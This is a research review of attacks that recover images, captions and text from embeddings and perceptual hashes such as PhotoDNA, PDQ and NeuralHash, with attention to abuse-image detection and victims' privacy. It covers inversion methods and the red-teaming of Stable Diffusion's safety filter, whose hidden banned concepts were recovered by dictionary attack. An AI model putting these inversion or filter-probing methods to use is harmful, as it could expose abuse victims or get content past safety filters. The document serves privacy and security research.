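To translate a new embedding e, the attacker computes e W. No training run is necessary.

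Here is the smallest useful example, with embeddings of two numbers. The victim's encoder gives (1, 0) for a picture of a dog and (0, 1) for a picture of a boat. The attacker's encoder gives (0, 1) for the same dog and (−1, 0) for the same boat. E_V is then the identity matrix, so W equals E_A:

W = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ]

Now the attacker steals (0.6, 0.8), the embedding of a picture they have never seen. The translation is

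0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The matrix here is a quarter turn, which preserves all the angles between embeddings. A picture that was fairly close to both the dog and the boat in the victim's space is therefore just as close to them in the attacker's. Embeddings from real encoders are not exact rotations of each other and often differ in length. The method works to the extent that the two encoders place the same pictures close together.

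The formula uses only embeddings, so the attacker does not need the weights of the victim's encoder. But the rows have to match, so the attacker must have some pictures that were run through the victim's encoder and know which embedding belongs to which picture. These pairs might come from a service that returns embeddings, or from a leak that includes some of the original pictures. An attacker who has only the embeddings of flagged images cannot compute W this way.

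The number of pairs matters as well. If the attacker had only the dog, the inverse would not exist. The usual fallback, the smallest W that fits, would be

W = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ]

This sends (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6), which points the same way as the attacker's embedding of the dog. With only one pair, the translation sends every picture whose embedding has a positive first number in that same direction. The result still looks partly right, because the cosine similarity between (0, 0.6) and the correct answer, (−0.8, 0.6), is 0.6. A translation can therefore score well above zero with no information about the particular picture.

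### Recovering a description

An attacker may need only a description of the image, which is easier to recover than the image itself. In the SLImE attack, described in the previous section, Chen and colleagues translate an embedding with the matrix W derived above, look up tags for the result, and have a language model write captions from the tags.

To prepare, they took about 122,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They cut the captions into short tags such as "wooden table", about 14 per photograph, and trained a model to rank tags by how well each one fits an embedding from their own encoder. Besides retrieving tags, they feed the translated embedding to an image generator to get a rough picture. A vision-language model then lists the objects in that picture and how they relate.

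They attacked two commercial encoders, from Google (Gemini) and Cohere, and two open ones, Nomic and CLIP. They tested on 500 COCO photographs and 500 from nocaps, a collection that includes objects rarely seen in COCO. The encoders' embeddings had between 768 and 1,536 numbers, and they fitted W with between one and 10,000 pairs. Only the largest set has enough pairs to determine W fully for every encoder.

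The F1 score measures the accuracy of the retrieved tags on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the share that were correct with the share of all correct tags that were retrieved. It stayed below 0.25 when only exact matches counted, but rose to as much as 0.8 when any of a tag's 50 nearest neighbours in meaning also counted.

That higher figure was scored against the tags that the attacker's own encoder would have retrieved from the original photograph, so it measures what the translation lost, not whether the tags were true. Each picture had 30 reference tags, so up to 1,500 different tags could count as correct. Scores were much lower against tags from captions that people had written.

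**Captions.** The researchers compared texts with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 100. With 10,000 pairs, the attack's captions scored nearly 50 against captions that a language model had written from the correct tags. On nocaps, against captions written by people, scores for the four encoders ranged from 34.9 to 38.7 for familiar objects and from 32.1 to 36.1 for unfamiliar ones. The matrix therefore still worked on pictures unlike those the attacker had used to fit it.

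A single pair already gave a score above 20. The algebra above suggests that this is what generic captions score on everyday photographs, because a matrix from one pair sends practically every picture in the same direction and the attack would retrieve the same tags each time. Only the rise from there to nearly 50 would then reflect information from the embeddings. Chen and colleagues instead take the first score as a sign that one leaked pair is enough to put embeddings at risk.

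The attack's score also has a ceiling below 100, because two people describing the same photograph choose different words. The language model the researchers used scored 54.4 against human captions when they gave it the correct tags. The range from the generic score to 54.4 is therefore a better scale for the attack than 0 to 100, although the two tests compared captions with different references.

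The researchers show the whole process for a photograph of an apartment kitchen. The attack retrieved tags such as "open kitchen" and "apartment kitchen" from the photograph's Gemini embedding, and a language model wrote the caption "An apartment kitchen with an open floor plan." People had described an apartment whose kitchen and dining area share one open space, so the caption was right, even about the apartment, which few would guess from the word "kitchen" alone.

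The generated picture was less reliable. In it, the vision-language model found a stove and a potted plant on the table, which it had not listed for the original, but not the refrigerator, microwave, shelves or sofa, which it had. It was also more confident that the generated picture showed a kitchen (1.0, against 0.95 for the original), presumably because the generator had drawn a more typical one. The plant would have misled anyone trying to identify the apartment from its contents.

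### Which details are real?

As with the plant, the less information an embedding carries about a particular picture, the more a good generator's output looks like a typical picture of the category, though it stays just as sharp.

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to reconstruct what people had seen from brain scans, where a weak signal also feeds a strong generator. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compressed scans of about 14,000 measurements to 50 numbers, and one reconstruction method still kept between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on the measure. Methods also scored surprisingly well when given random numbers instead of a scan. The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained convincing pictures from scrambled brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

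These studies concern brain scans, but their controls apply directly to embeddings. Mayo and colleagues recommend running a method on random input to find the floor, running it on the generator's ideal input to find the ceiling, and then varying how much of the signal it receives. If the score hardly changes when most of the signal is gone, it comes mainly from the generator rather than the signal.

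An attack's measured success at recovering images from embeddings depends on the baseline. Suppose the original image is the dog in the snow. If the baseline is random pictures, a reconstruction can score well just by showing a dog. If the baseline is reconstructions from the embeddings of other dogs in snow, it has to recover details particular to this image, such as the dog's markings or collar. The same applies to tests of whether a reconstruction is closer to the original than to a set of decoys. Decoys from other categories make the test easy, because the category alone is enough to identify the original.

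The stricter comparison is the relevant one for a victim of abuse, because the particular details matter most. DiffMI's test comes close to it, since it used random faces rather than random images of any kind. Most tests on general encoders have no equivalent, so it is hard to judge the risk from their attractive reconstructions.

Researchers can also test a single detail. For example, they can recolour the dog's collar from red to blue, embed the new photograph, and reconstruct it from the embedding. If the reconstructed collar is also blue, the colour came from the embedding.

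An attacker cannot compare a reconstruction with the original image, because they don't have the original. They can generate many reconstructions from the same embedding and trust the details that recur, but a detail may recur only because the generator tends to add it, such as a plant on a kitchen table. They can also embed the reconstruction and check that the result matches the stolen embedding, but the meaningless noise that Croce and colleagues produced also passes this check.

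## Have the codes used to detect abuse images been reversed?

Researchers have partly reversed perceptual hashes, the short codes that let platforms recognise copies of known abuse images. These are the abuse-detection systems they have mainly tested. Two teams recovered blurred thumbnails from PhotoDNA, the most widely used of these codes, and a third recovered rough shapes. There is weaker evidence that two shorter codes, PDQ and NeuralHash, can be reversed. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that all three codes protect the original pictures well enough.

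### Three codes and how they work

| Code | Owner and year | Length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | 1,152 bits (144 numbers from 0 to 255) | Fixed arithmetic on a greyscale copy of the picture |
| PDQ | Meta, 2019 | 256 bits | Fixed arithmetic, which Meta published |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | A trained neural network, then a reduction to bits |

Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but a compiled copy leaked in 2021, and since then outsiders have been able to compute the hash of any picture. To compare two hashes made of bits, software usually counts the share of positions at which they differ, called the normalised Hamming distance:

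δ(h, h′) = (number of positions where h and h′ differ) / (number of bits)

Of the codes tested, NeuralHash is the most similar to a safety classifier's embedding. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes how NeuralHash resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it to a network with 1.8 million parameters, which returns an embedding of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture and different embeddings to different pictures.

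A second step multiplies the embedding z by 96 fixed lists of numbers, b₁ to b₉₆, and keeps only the sign of each result:

hᵢ = 1 if bᵢ · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

In the researchers' example, results of 20.54, 9.33, 8.81, −7.33 and 5.37 become the bits 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

Each bᵢ defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. Designers of such codes often choose the planes at random. A random plane separates two embeddings with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them, so on average

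δ = θ/π

Anyone with two hashes can therefore estimate the cosine similarity of the embeddings behind them as cos(πδ), where δ is the fraction of bits that differ. If 10% of the bits differ, the angle is about 18 degrees and the similarity about 0.95. If half differ, the similarity is about zero. The estimate is rough with only 96 planes, but the hash is still a coarse copy of the embedding, reduced from 4,096 bits to 96.

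A safety classifier's encoder differs from Apple's network mainly in the task it was trained for. PhotoDNA and PDQ don't use a trained network, so results on them are weaker evidence about classifiers.

### What the owners promise

Microsoft tells customers that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible", so nobody can use it to recreate an image or identify a person or object in one.

NCMEC makes a similar promise to users of Take It Down, its service for anyone who appears in a nude or sexual image taken before they turned 18. The image stays on the user's device, which computes a hash and sends it to NCMEC. NCMEC then shares the hash with participating platforms, which can look for copies. NCMEC says in its FAQ that images and videos "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values".

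Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, inspected the site's code and found that it uses PDQ. They report that the site received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023. Some of those hashes may come from unpublished pictures, so a leak could expose an image that would otherwise have stayed private.

Any code this short is irreversible in the sense that nobody can recover every pixel from it, for the counting reasons given earlier. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) sets a higher standard. An attacker should not be able to find any picture with the given hash, or one very close to it, and should not be able to infer anything meaningful about the original. The second requirement is the one a worried teenager would care about, and most of the tests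 below bear on it.

### The tests from 2019 to 2022

Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai (2019), in *Privacy verification of photoDNA based on machine learning*, trained a classifier to sort pictures using only their PhotoDNA hashes. It was right 57.2% of the time, and they concluded that PhotoDNA resists this kind of attack. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of classes. Guessing would be right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, so 57.2% could mean a slight leak or a large one. A better classifier might also recover more information from the hashes.

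In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye tested Microsoft's claim more directly. He used the leaked software to compute the hashes of a large collection of pictures, then trained a decoder to turn each hash's 144 numbers back into a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. The reconstructed pictures showed rough body shapes and faces, at a quality he compared to thumbnails.

Athalye trained versions of the decoder on celebrity portraits, on everyday scenes from COCO, on 100,000 pictures from Reddit and on a mixture of all three. The portrait version was best at faces but tended to put faces into other pictures too. The COCO version could still rebuild a portrait, and the mixture worked well on all kinds of picture. Some reconstructions contained traces of the "image unavailable" placeholders that were common in the Reddit collection. The colours were also guesses, because PhotoDNA first discards colour.

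He chose most of the published examples for their quality, but also showed five picked at random from COCO. He gave no scores, so the evidence is visual.

Struppek and colleagues tried attribute inference on NeuralHash in 2022. They computed hashes for 732,000 photographs from ImageNet and trained a small network to guess from each 96-bit hash what the photograph showed. In a second test, they merged ImageNet's classes into 85 broad categories.

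| Guessing from a NeuralHash | First guess right | By chance | Right within ten guesses | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 4.3% | 0.1% | 17.8% | 1% |
| 85 broad categories | 8.8% | 1.2% | 38.6% | 11.8% |

The network did far better than chance, but its first guess was wrong more than nine times out of ten. It was much more accurate on some subjects, recognising 52% of website screenshots and 36% of pandas.

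The researchers accept that a single hash may reveal little, because a guess based on it is very uncertain. They worry more about someone who holds many hashes from one person, since the errors tend to cancel out and that person's photo collection could be identified by general subject. The attack needs only black-box access to the hash function. It also shows that the 96-bit hashes still contain some information about subject matter, even though the network was trained to recognise copies, without class labels.

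### Faces from four hashes

Hawkes and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and a simpler code called aHash. They trained one network to generate an image of a face from its code and another to tell the generated images from real photographs, so that each improved the other. They used only 1,000 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and trained for about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015.

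The example reconstructions match the originals in hair length, hair shade (light or dark), face shape and some of the background. The researchers judged PhotoDNA's reconstructions the best by eye, and suggest this may be because its hash is the longest. NeuralHash was harder to reverse, perhaps because its bits do not correspond to particular places in the picture.

For a more objective measure, they hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the share of bits that agreed, which is 1 − δ. The averages depended heavily on which hash did the measuring:

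| Hash under attack | Agreement measured by aHash | By PDQ | By NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

Two strings of coin flips agree at about half of their positions, so Hawkes and colleagues are mistaken to argue that even 50% agreement means the attack reconstructed half of the image's features correctly. The PDQ scores are therefore only 3 to 11 points above the 50% expected by chance.

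The baseline agreement between different pictures is probably higher for NeuralHash. Madden and colleagues note that the NeuralHashes of different pictures often agree in about 70% of their bits. The hashes of portraits are even more alike. If 96-bit hashes behaved like random numbers, it would take about 2^48 pictures to find two with the same hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several matches among only 2^16 (65,536) celebrity faces, about as many as one would expect from a random 31-bit code. The wrong celebrity's face could therefore score well on this measure.

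The researchers could have settled the matter by scoring each reconstruction against other people's portraits as well as against the original. Without that baseline, the printed examples are better evidence than the averages, and they support the attack on PhotoDNA more strongly than the one on PDQ.

Microsoft's claim was already in doubt before Hawkes and colleagues' study, because Athalye had recovered many kinds of pictures from PhotoDNA hashes. The evidence against NCMEC's assurance comes mainly from a small set of celebrity portraits. Hawkes and colleagues call the assurance "fundamentally wrong", which is fair if the assurance means that a hash reveals nothing about a picture's appearance, but they did not show that anyone could rebuild a typical picture from a Take It Down hash.

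They advise people to use such services only for images that are already online or that they have serious reason to think soon will be. A child being blackmailed with a picture meets that condition. The blackmailer is an immediate threat, while an inversion requires an attacker who has obtained the hashes.

### Rebuilding shapes without training pictures

All of these reconstructions came from networks trained on other pictures, so they were partly guesswork. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) instead worked out a mathematical description of PhotoDNA. Its outputs matched those of the real PhotoDNA on a large database of test images, and they looked for weaknesses in the formula.

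They found that the function is piecewise linear. For pictures that are similar enough, each number in the hash is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, plus a constant. A hash therefore works like a set of simultaneous equations about the picture. Because there are far fewer equations than pixels, many pictures satisfy them, but those pictures have some things in common.

A much simpler code shows why. Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels with brightnesses a, b, c and d, and the code stores only two sums:

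a + b = 2 and c + d = 10

If no brightness can be negative, every picture that fits the code has a dark left pair and a right pair that is much brighter overall. The code doesn't show how the 10 divides between c and d. The attacker recovers the broad pattern but not the detail, which is roughly what happened with PhotoDNA.

The researchers used standard optimisation methods to find pictures that satisfy the equations, and could recover rough shapes from a hash. These methods need no training pictures, so the shapes cannot come from similar photographs that a network was trained on. The study is therefore the strongest evidence that PhotoDNA hashes contain visible information about the original, although its shapes are cruder than Athalye's thumbnails.

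They could also produce a different, natural-looking picture with exactly the same hash as a given one. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. PhotoDNA therefore fails both parts of Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's standard.

The formula also limits what an attacker can learn, because the hash depends only on the sum of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. A red school jumper and a green one with the same sums give the same hash, so any colour in a reconstruction is invented, even one that might seem to identify a school.

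### Why one team found the hashes safe

Madden and colleagues ran an attack similar to Athalye's and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a decoder to rebuild 64-by-64-pixel images from each of the three hashes, using handwritten digits, CelebA portraits and STL-10, a varied set of animal and vehicle photographs. They scored the results with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

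| Average SSIM | Digits | Celebrity faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | not reported | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Researchers had some success reconstructing digits and faces from PhotoDNA codes. With varied photographs, they got anything meaningful only after converting the pictures to black and white, and they counted the result as a failure. They argue that digits all have much the same layout, as do aligned portraits, so a decoder can produce something plausible by drawing the usual layout.

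This is a good objection to the face results of Hawkes and colleagues, who tested only faces, but it does not explain everything in the table. A decoder that simply drew a typical face would have scored about the same with either hash, yet the score was 0.57 from PhotoDNA and 0.29 from NeuralHash on the same kind of portrait. Some of that gap may come from how well each decoder trained, but much of it probably comes from information in the longer hash.

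Madden and colleagues also say that Athalye drew a false conclusion because he used only CelebA, but he trained on everyday scenes and Reddit pictures too, and got recognisable results with them. The two outcomes on varied pictures may differ because of the amount of training data. Athalye trained his best decoder on a large mixed collection, whereas Madden and colleagues designed theirs for an attacker with little data. If so, their failure shows what such an attacker can do and tells us little about what information the hash contains.

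Their other explanation is that hashes vary unpredictably. A tiny change to a picture may flip several bits more or less at random. A black-box search uses the effects of such changes to estimate which way to alter the picture, and the estimate involves dividing by the size of the change, which magnifies the random variation. With typical values of 0.1 for the variation and 0.001 for the change, the noise in the estimate is 0.1/0.001 = 100, which is much larger than the useful signal.

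That argument holds for a search by repeated queries. It does not apply to a trained decoder, which does not need to estimate how the hash responds to small changes. It also fails once the attacker has the formula, as Deryck and colleagues did, because the formula gives the exact direction of change.

Madden and colleagues propose that hash owners deliberately flip some bits as a defence. On the varied photographs, flipping 10% of the bits left all the average scores unchanged, and flipping 20% cut PhotoDNA's SSIM from 0.41 to 0.26. Natural variation in a hash is therefore unlikely to stop the attack.

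The teams also differed over what counts as a successful attack. Athalye, and Hawkes and colleagues, both asked whether the reconstruction visibly resembled the original. Deryck and colleagues asked whether any shapes survived. Madden and colleagues wanted to match a reconstructed face to the right person, but reported that even their best results failed. These findings are compatible. Hawkes and colleagues did not run the reconstructed faces through a recognition system, so their study does not contradict Madden and colleagues on identity.

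The standard for a successful reversal depends on who holds the hash. A stranger would probably need a recognisable face to find a victim, but a thumbnail might be enough for someone who knows the child. Anyone who already has a copy of the picture can hash it and check whether the result is in a leaked list, without reversing anything.

### How the owners responded

Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and had received no reply when they published. NCMEC's assurance was still on the Take It Down site in July 2026. In Royal Holloway's announcement of the study, Hawkes said that organisations should protect perceptual hashes as securely as the original images. The researchers want services like Take It Down to use cryptographic matching, which would let platforms find copies without receiving the other hashes.

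According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Microsoft privately confirmed to Deryck and colleagues that at least some of their attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The details are confidential for safety reasons, so it is not clear whether the confirmed attacks include the recovery of shapes.

The paper appeared on 11 March 2026. Eight days later, in Microsoft's *EU lawmakers must act now to ensure the continued protection of children* (2026), a group of technology companies urged the European Union to extend the legal basis for voluntary scanning and described the technology as "irreversible digital fingerprinting".

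Microsoft wrote in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (May 2026) that it had given StopNCII.org, a service for people whose intimate images are shared without consent, a version of PhotoDNA that runs on the victim's device. The company said it had also extended its use of the service's hashes from the search engine Bing to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox. Computing the hash on the device keeps the picture private from the service, but it does not stop someone who obtains the hash from trying to reverse it.

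Struppek and colleagues told Apple about their NeuralHash results. Apple has responded to findings about another weakness, that different pictures can share a hash. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later reported such pictures, Apple reproduced all of their results and said it was looking for solutions. Apple had dropped its plan to scan iCloud photographs with NeuralHash after public criticism, but the software remains on its devices.

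The dispute now bears on proposed EU legislation to scan private messages. As of 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed an open letter against the proposals, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They wrote that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are much less precise and secure than their makers first claimed, and cited recent work on PhotoDNA. Preneel is the letter's press contact for Belgium, so the letter does not independently confirm his results. Scanning on users' own devices would make inversion more serious because, as Deryck and colleagues warn, every device might then hold a large database of hashes.

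### What carries over to a classifier's embedding

NeuralHash's embedding must leak at least as much as its hash, because anyone with the embedding's 128 numbers and the 96 planes can compute the hash and then make the same guesses about the picture that Struppek and colleagues made. The embedding also contains its distance from each plane, which the hash does not include. None of these studies attacked the embedding directly, so the size of any additional leak is unknown.

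The same argument gives no figure for another company's encoder, but that encoder's embeddings probably also reveal something about a picture's subject. Chen and colleagues recovered tags and captions from general image embeddings, and they attribute the leak to similar pictures having embeddings that are close together. NeuralHash is trained with a similar aim, but mainly for copies of the same picture. A general encoder such as CLIP groups pictures by what they show, so its embeddings should reveal more about the subject than NeuralHash does.

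PhotoDNA computes its hash from the brightness of particular parts of the picture, so the hash helps a decoder put light and dark areas in the right places. A classifier's summary vector is not designed to record this layout. Athalye's thumbnails are therefore poor evidence that an attacker could get similar thumbnails from a classifier's embedding. The attacker might instead recover a description of the image.

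The poor recovery from NeuralHash also does not show that embeddings are safe. A NeuralHash has only 96 bits, and this small size may protect it. A 768-number CLIP embedding takes 256 times as many bits as a NeuralHash and about 21 times as many as a PhotoDNA hash. Earlier experiments with rounding showed that those bits may hold much less information than their number suggests, but a classifier's embedding is still unlikely to be too small to leak information.

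Identity leakage is harder to judge from the hash tests, because none of them measured it with a face-recognition system. George and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that attackers could recover little about identity from the embeddings of CLIP and similar encoders. That result may not hold for abuse detectors, because those encoders had not trained on abuse imagery, while a detector's maker might train on pictures of the same victims many times.

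A search of recent preprints found no direct inversion of the embeddings of an abuse-image or nudity classifier. The closest result was Chen and colleagues' attack on general encoders. This gap matters less for a nudity filter built on an unchanged CLIP, such as NVIDIA's, because attacks on CLIP's embeddings apply to it directly, though their effectiveness on explicit pictures remains untested.

The gap in evidence is more serious for a detector whose maker retrained the encoder on abuse images. Outside researchers usually cannot get the encoder, and in most countries they cannot legally hold the images they would need to check a reconstruction. An organisation legally authorised to hold the images could test whether its own embeddings can be reversed and publish only the scores, but no such test appears to be public.

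## What can be recovered from embeddings of text and of banned concepts?

Outsiders have recovered the banned words from the embeddings in the safety filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion. These embeddings represented words, not flagged pictures, so the leak exposed no victims. The same method also works on short chat messages, where it can expose victims.

### How the filter compares a picture with hidden words

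The filter checks each picture after Stable Diffusion has generated it and before the user sees it. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the software measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 fixed ones. Stable Diffusion's developers made each of the 17 by passing a word or short phrase through CLIP's text encoder. They needed no example pictures because CLIP gives pictures and matching captions similar embeddings.

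Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. Even a fitting caption is usually far from its picture in CLIP's space, so a score this low can still indicate a match. Three further embeddings represent "special care" concepts. If a picture is close to one of them, the software lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. For example, a picture that scores 0.185 against "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19, passes the filter unless it also resembles a special care concept. In that case the threshold drops to 0.18 and the user sees a black square.

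The code for Stable Diffusion's safety filter was public, but the developers withheld the words for its banned concepts. They told Rando, Paleka and colleagues, who wrote *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

### Why a list of likely words was enough

Rando and colleagues guessed that the hidden phrases were short and in English. They took the 10,000 most common English words, added public lists of offensive words, body parts and popular Reddit forums, and ran everything through the same version of CLIP. A similarity of 1 with a hidden embedding meant they had found the word. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and two of the three special care concepts. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card.

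This dictionary attack works because there are few possible words. Identifying one word out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits. The embedding is 24,576 bits long, but its length doesn't protect the word, because the attacker can run the encoder on all 10,000 candidates instead of inverting the embedding. Weak passwords are vulnerable for the same reason, however good the hash function.

CLIP embeddings also hide their inputs much less well than password hashes do. A nearly correct guess has a nearly correct embedding, whereas a nearly correct password has a completely different hash that gives no hint the guess was close. The researchers' list held single words, and several of the hidden concepts were two-word phrases. The separate words in a phrase such as "explicit content" already scored high, so the researchers could tell which words to combine without trying all 100 million pairs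 of common words, which would have taken about a week at the same speed.

For the three concepts the researchers missed, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. After their paper came out, they learned that LAION had posted the list of concepts in plain text in the code repository of its own NSFW detector. The list confirmed their exact matches, but it also showed that a near match can differ substantially in meaning. One guess, with a similarity of 0.93, had "person" where the real phrase had "child".

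### What the recovered list showed about the filter

All 17 concepts were sexual and none covered violence or gore, which explained why the researchers had been able to generate violent pictures without triggering the filter. The special care concepts all described children, but they tightened the thresholds only for sexual content, so violent pictures of children passed too.

The list also helped explain false alarms. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but it blocked none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw".

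Rando and colleagues argue that the developers should have published the banned words, since people who built products on Stable Diffusion could not tell what the filter missed. They add that a hidden list could also be used for censorship. Secrecy does little to keep evaders from learning where the gaps are when anyone can recover the list in an afternoon. It then mostly affects people who had no reason to attack the filter.

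The risk is different when the embeddings represent text a person wrote, as in Roblox's index of removed chat. A thief who also had the encoder could embed likely opening messages and look for matches in the index. An offender with the same access who had kept their own chats could test the exact text and find out which of their conversations moderators had flagged.

Checking a list of candidate messages stops working as messages get longer. Eight words picked freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give about 2^106 possible messages, far too many to try one by one, so an attacker has to build up a guess piece by piece.

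### From loose words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a network to list the words in a sentence, without their order, from the sentence's embedding. They trained it on 200,000 sentences from books and tested it on 100,000 other sentences. The F1 score was between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the encoder. Training on Wikipedia articles instead lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.05, so an attacker does not need text that closely resembles the victim's.

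A white-box search for words whose embedding matched the target scored below 0.01 on BERT, a widely used encoder with 12 layers. The score rose to 0.50 with a learned linear map from BERT's last layer back to its first, where a sentence is just the average of its word vectors. The last layer had therefore kept information about the words that the first search failed to find.

Embeddings also revealed who wrote a sentence. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of several hundred authors, a simple classifier trained on embeddings identified the writer 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. This is a separate risk for a store of flagged chat, because someone who has a few messages by a known person could search the store for that person's other messages without reconstructing any of them.

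In 2023 Li, Xu and Song published an attack in which they trained a language model to reconstruct whole sentences from their embeddings, giving it the embedding in place of the first word. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated the work on five encoders and got F1 scores mostly within one or two points of the original. The scores were 53 to 63 out of 100 on casual chat, with sentences of about 12 words, and 32 to 36 on Wikipedia sentences of about 18 words.

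The replication also found that the older word-listing methods did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia sentences, one of them beat the new sentence-writing attack by one to three points on word overlap. But word overlap includes easily guessed words such as "the" and "is". When the researchers counted only named entities, such as people and places, the older methods recovered fewer than 3% of them. The sentence-writing attack recovered 26% to 51% in the chat and 12% to 17% in the Wikipedia text, which contains a far greater variety of names. Named-entity recovery matters much more than word overlap to anyone worried about a victim's name.

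### Correcting a guess by embedding it again

The attacks above make one guess and stop. Morris and colleagues got their much higher recovery rates by checking each guess against the encoder. Their method, Vec2Text, works in a loop:

1. A first network turns the stolen embedding e into a guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, ê.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the text of the guess, and writes a better guess.
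4. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats the third step until the match stops improving.

The difference e − ê gives the corrector the direction in which the guess is wrong. In one example, the target was a Wikipedia sentence with a German glass artist's name, date and place of birth, and profession. The first guess had the right name, month and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and the full profession, and scored 0.99. The third corrected the day and town and lacked only a comma, which the fourth added to score 1.00.

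With re-encoding, the loop recovered 52.0% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, up from 1.5% for the first guess. A corrector trained without seeing the guess's embedding recovered only 4.2%. The first guess made little difference, since the loop still recovered 50.0% after 20 rounds when it started from a string of random tokens. Nearly all the information therefore came from the stolen embedding.

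In the most worrying test, Morris and colleagues used hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the real ones. The correction loop recovered 26% of the notes word for word and 89% of the full names, while a single guess without correction recovered 11% of the full names. The loop can recover a name even when it gets the rest of the note wrong, though it sometimes alters names too. In one example, the surname Arntson came back as Arpson.

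Flagged chat messages are shorter and more casual than hospital notes. The study's closest test to such messages used questions from the website Quora, which averaged 16 tokens. A Vec2Text model trained on web passages recovered 66% of these questions exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes found that recovery also depends on the kind of text. On OpenAI's encoder they recovered exactly 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets, compared with 47.4% of health questions of the same length. The health questions often followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to recover. Exact recovery of the general instructions fell to 19.8% when a language model reworded them. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding, so it is unclear how much of each figure comes from the attacking model's knowledge of common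 phrases. If formulaic text is easier to recover, grooming messages that follow a script may be as well, but nobody has published a test on them.

### Attacks that need few or no matched pairs

Training Vec2Text requires about five million passages and their embeddings from the victim's encoder. This isn't much of an obstacle, since Morris and colleagues estimated that OpenAI would have charged $35 for the embeddings in 2023, and training took two days on four graphics cards. But the attacker has to collect new embeddings and train again for each encoder.

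Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed that step. A language model proposes likely next words, and the attacker embeds each partial sentence with the victim's encoder and extends only those that best match the target embedding. A second round searches for sentences similar to the best match. A small correction model then corrects the wording. Because this model doesn't take embeddings as input, the researchers could train it once on one encoder and use it on the others.

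This recovered the wording only approximately, with F1 scores of 50 to 60 on 32-token passages. Vec2Text had reached 99 on one of the same encoders, but with different text. One email from the Enron archive mentioned St. Lucie County, something being printed, and a picture that was making money. The reconstruction was ungrammatical but contained all of this except the word "County". Reconstructing each email took about 30 seconds on one graphics card.

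The researchers report that more than 80% of the reconstructed Enron emails leaked information, based on asking GPT-4 whether each reconstruction revealed "any information" about the original. This is a very lenient test, and they did not report how often GPT-4 answers yes when given a reconstruction of a different email. The example reconstructions are therefore better evidence of leakage than the percentage.

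*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other attacks of this kind. ALGEN, from 2025, needs only a small leaked sample and black-box access. The attacker trains a text generator on their own encoder and fits a linear map from the victim's embeddings to that encoder's embeddings, the same alignment that works for images. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked data. A language model writes candidate sentences, and the attacker sends them to the victim's encoder and uses the returned embeddings to improve the map.

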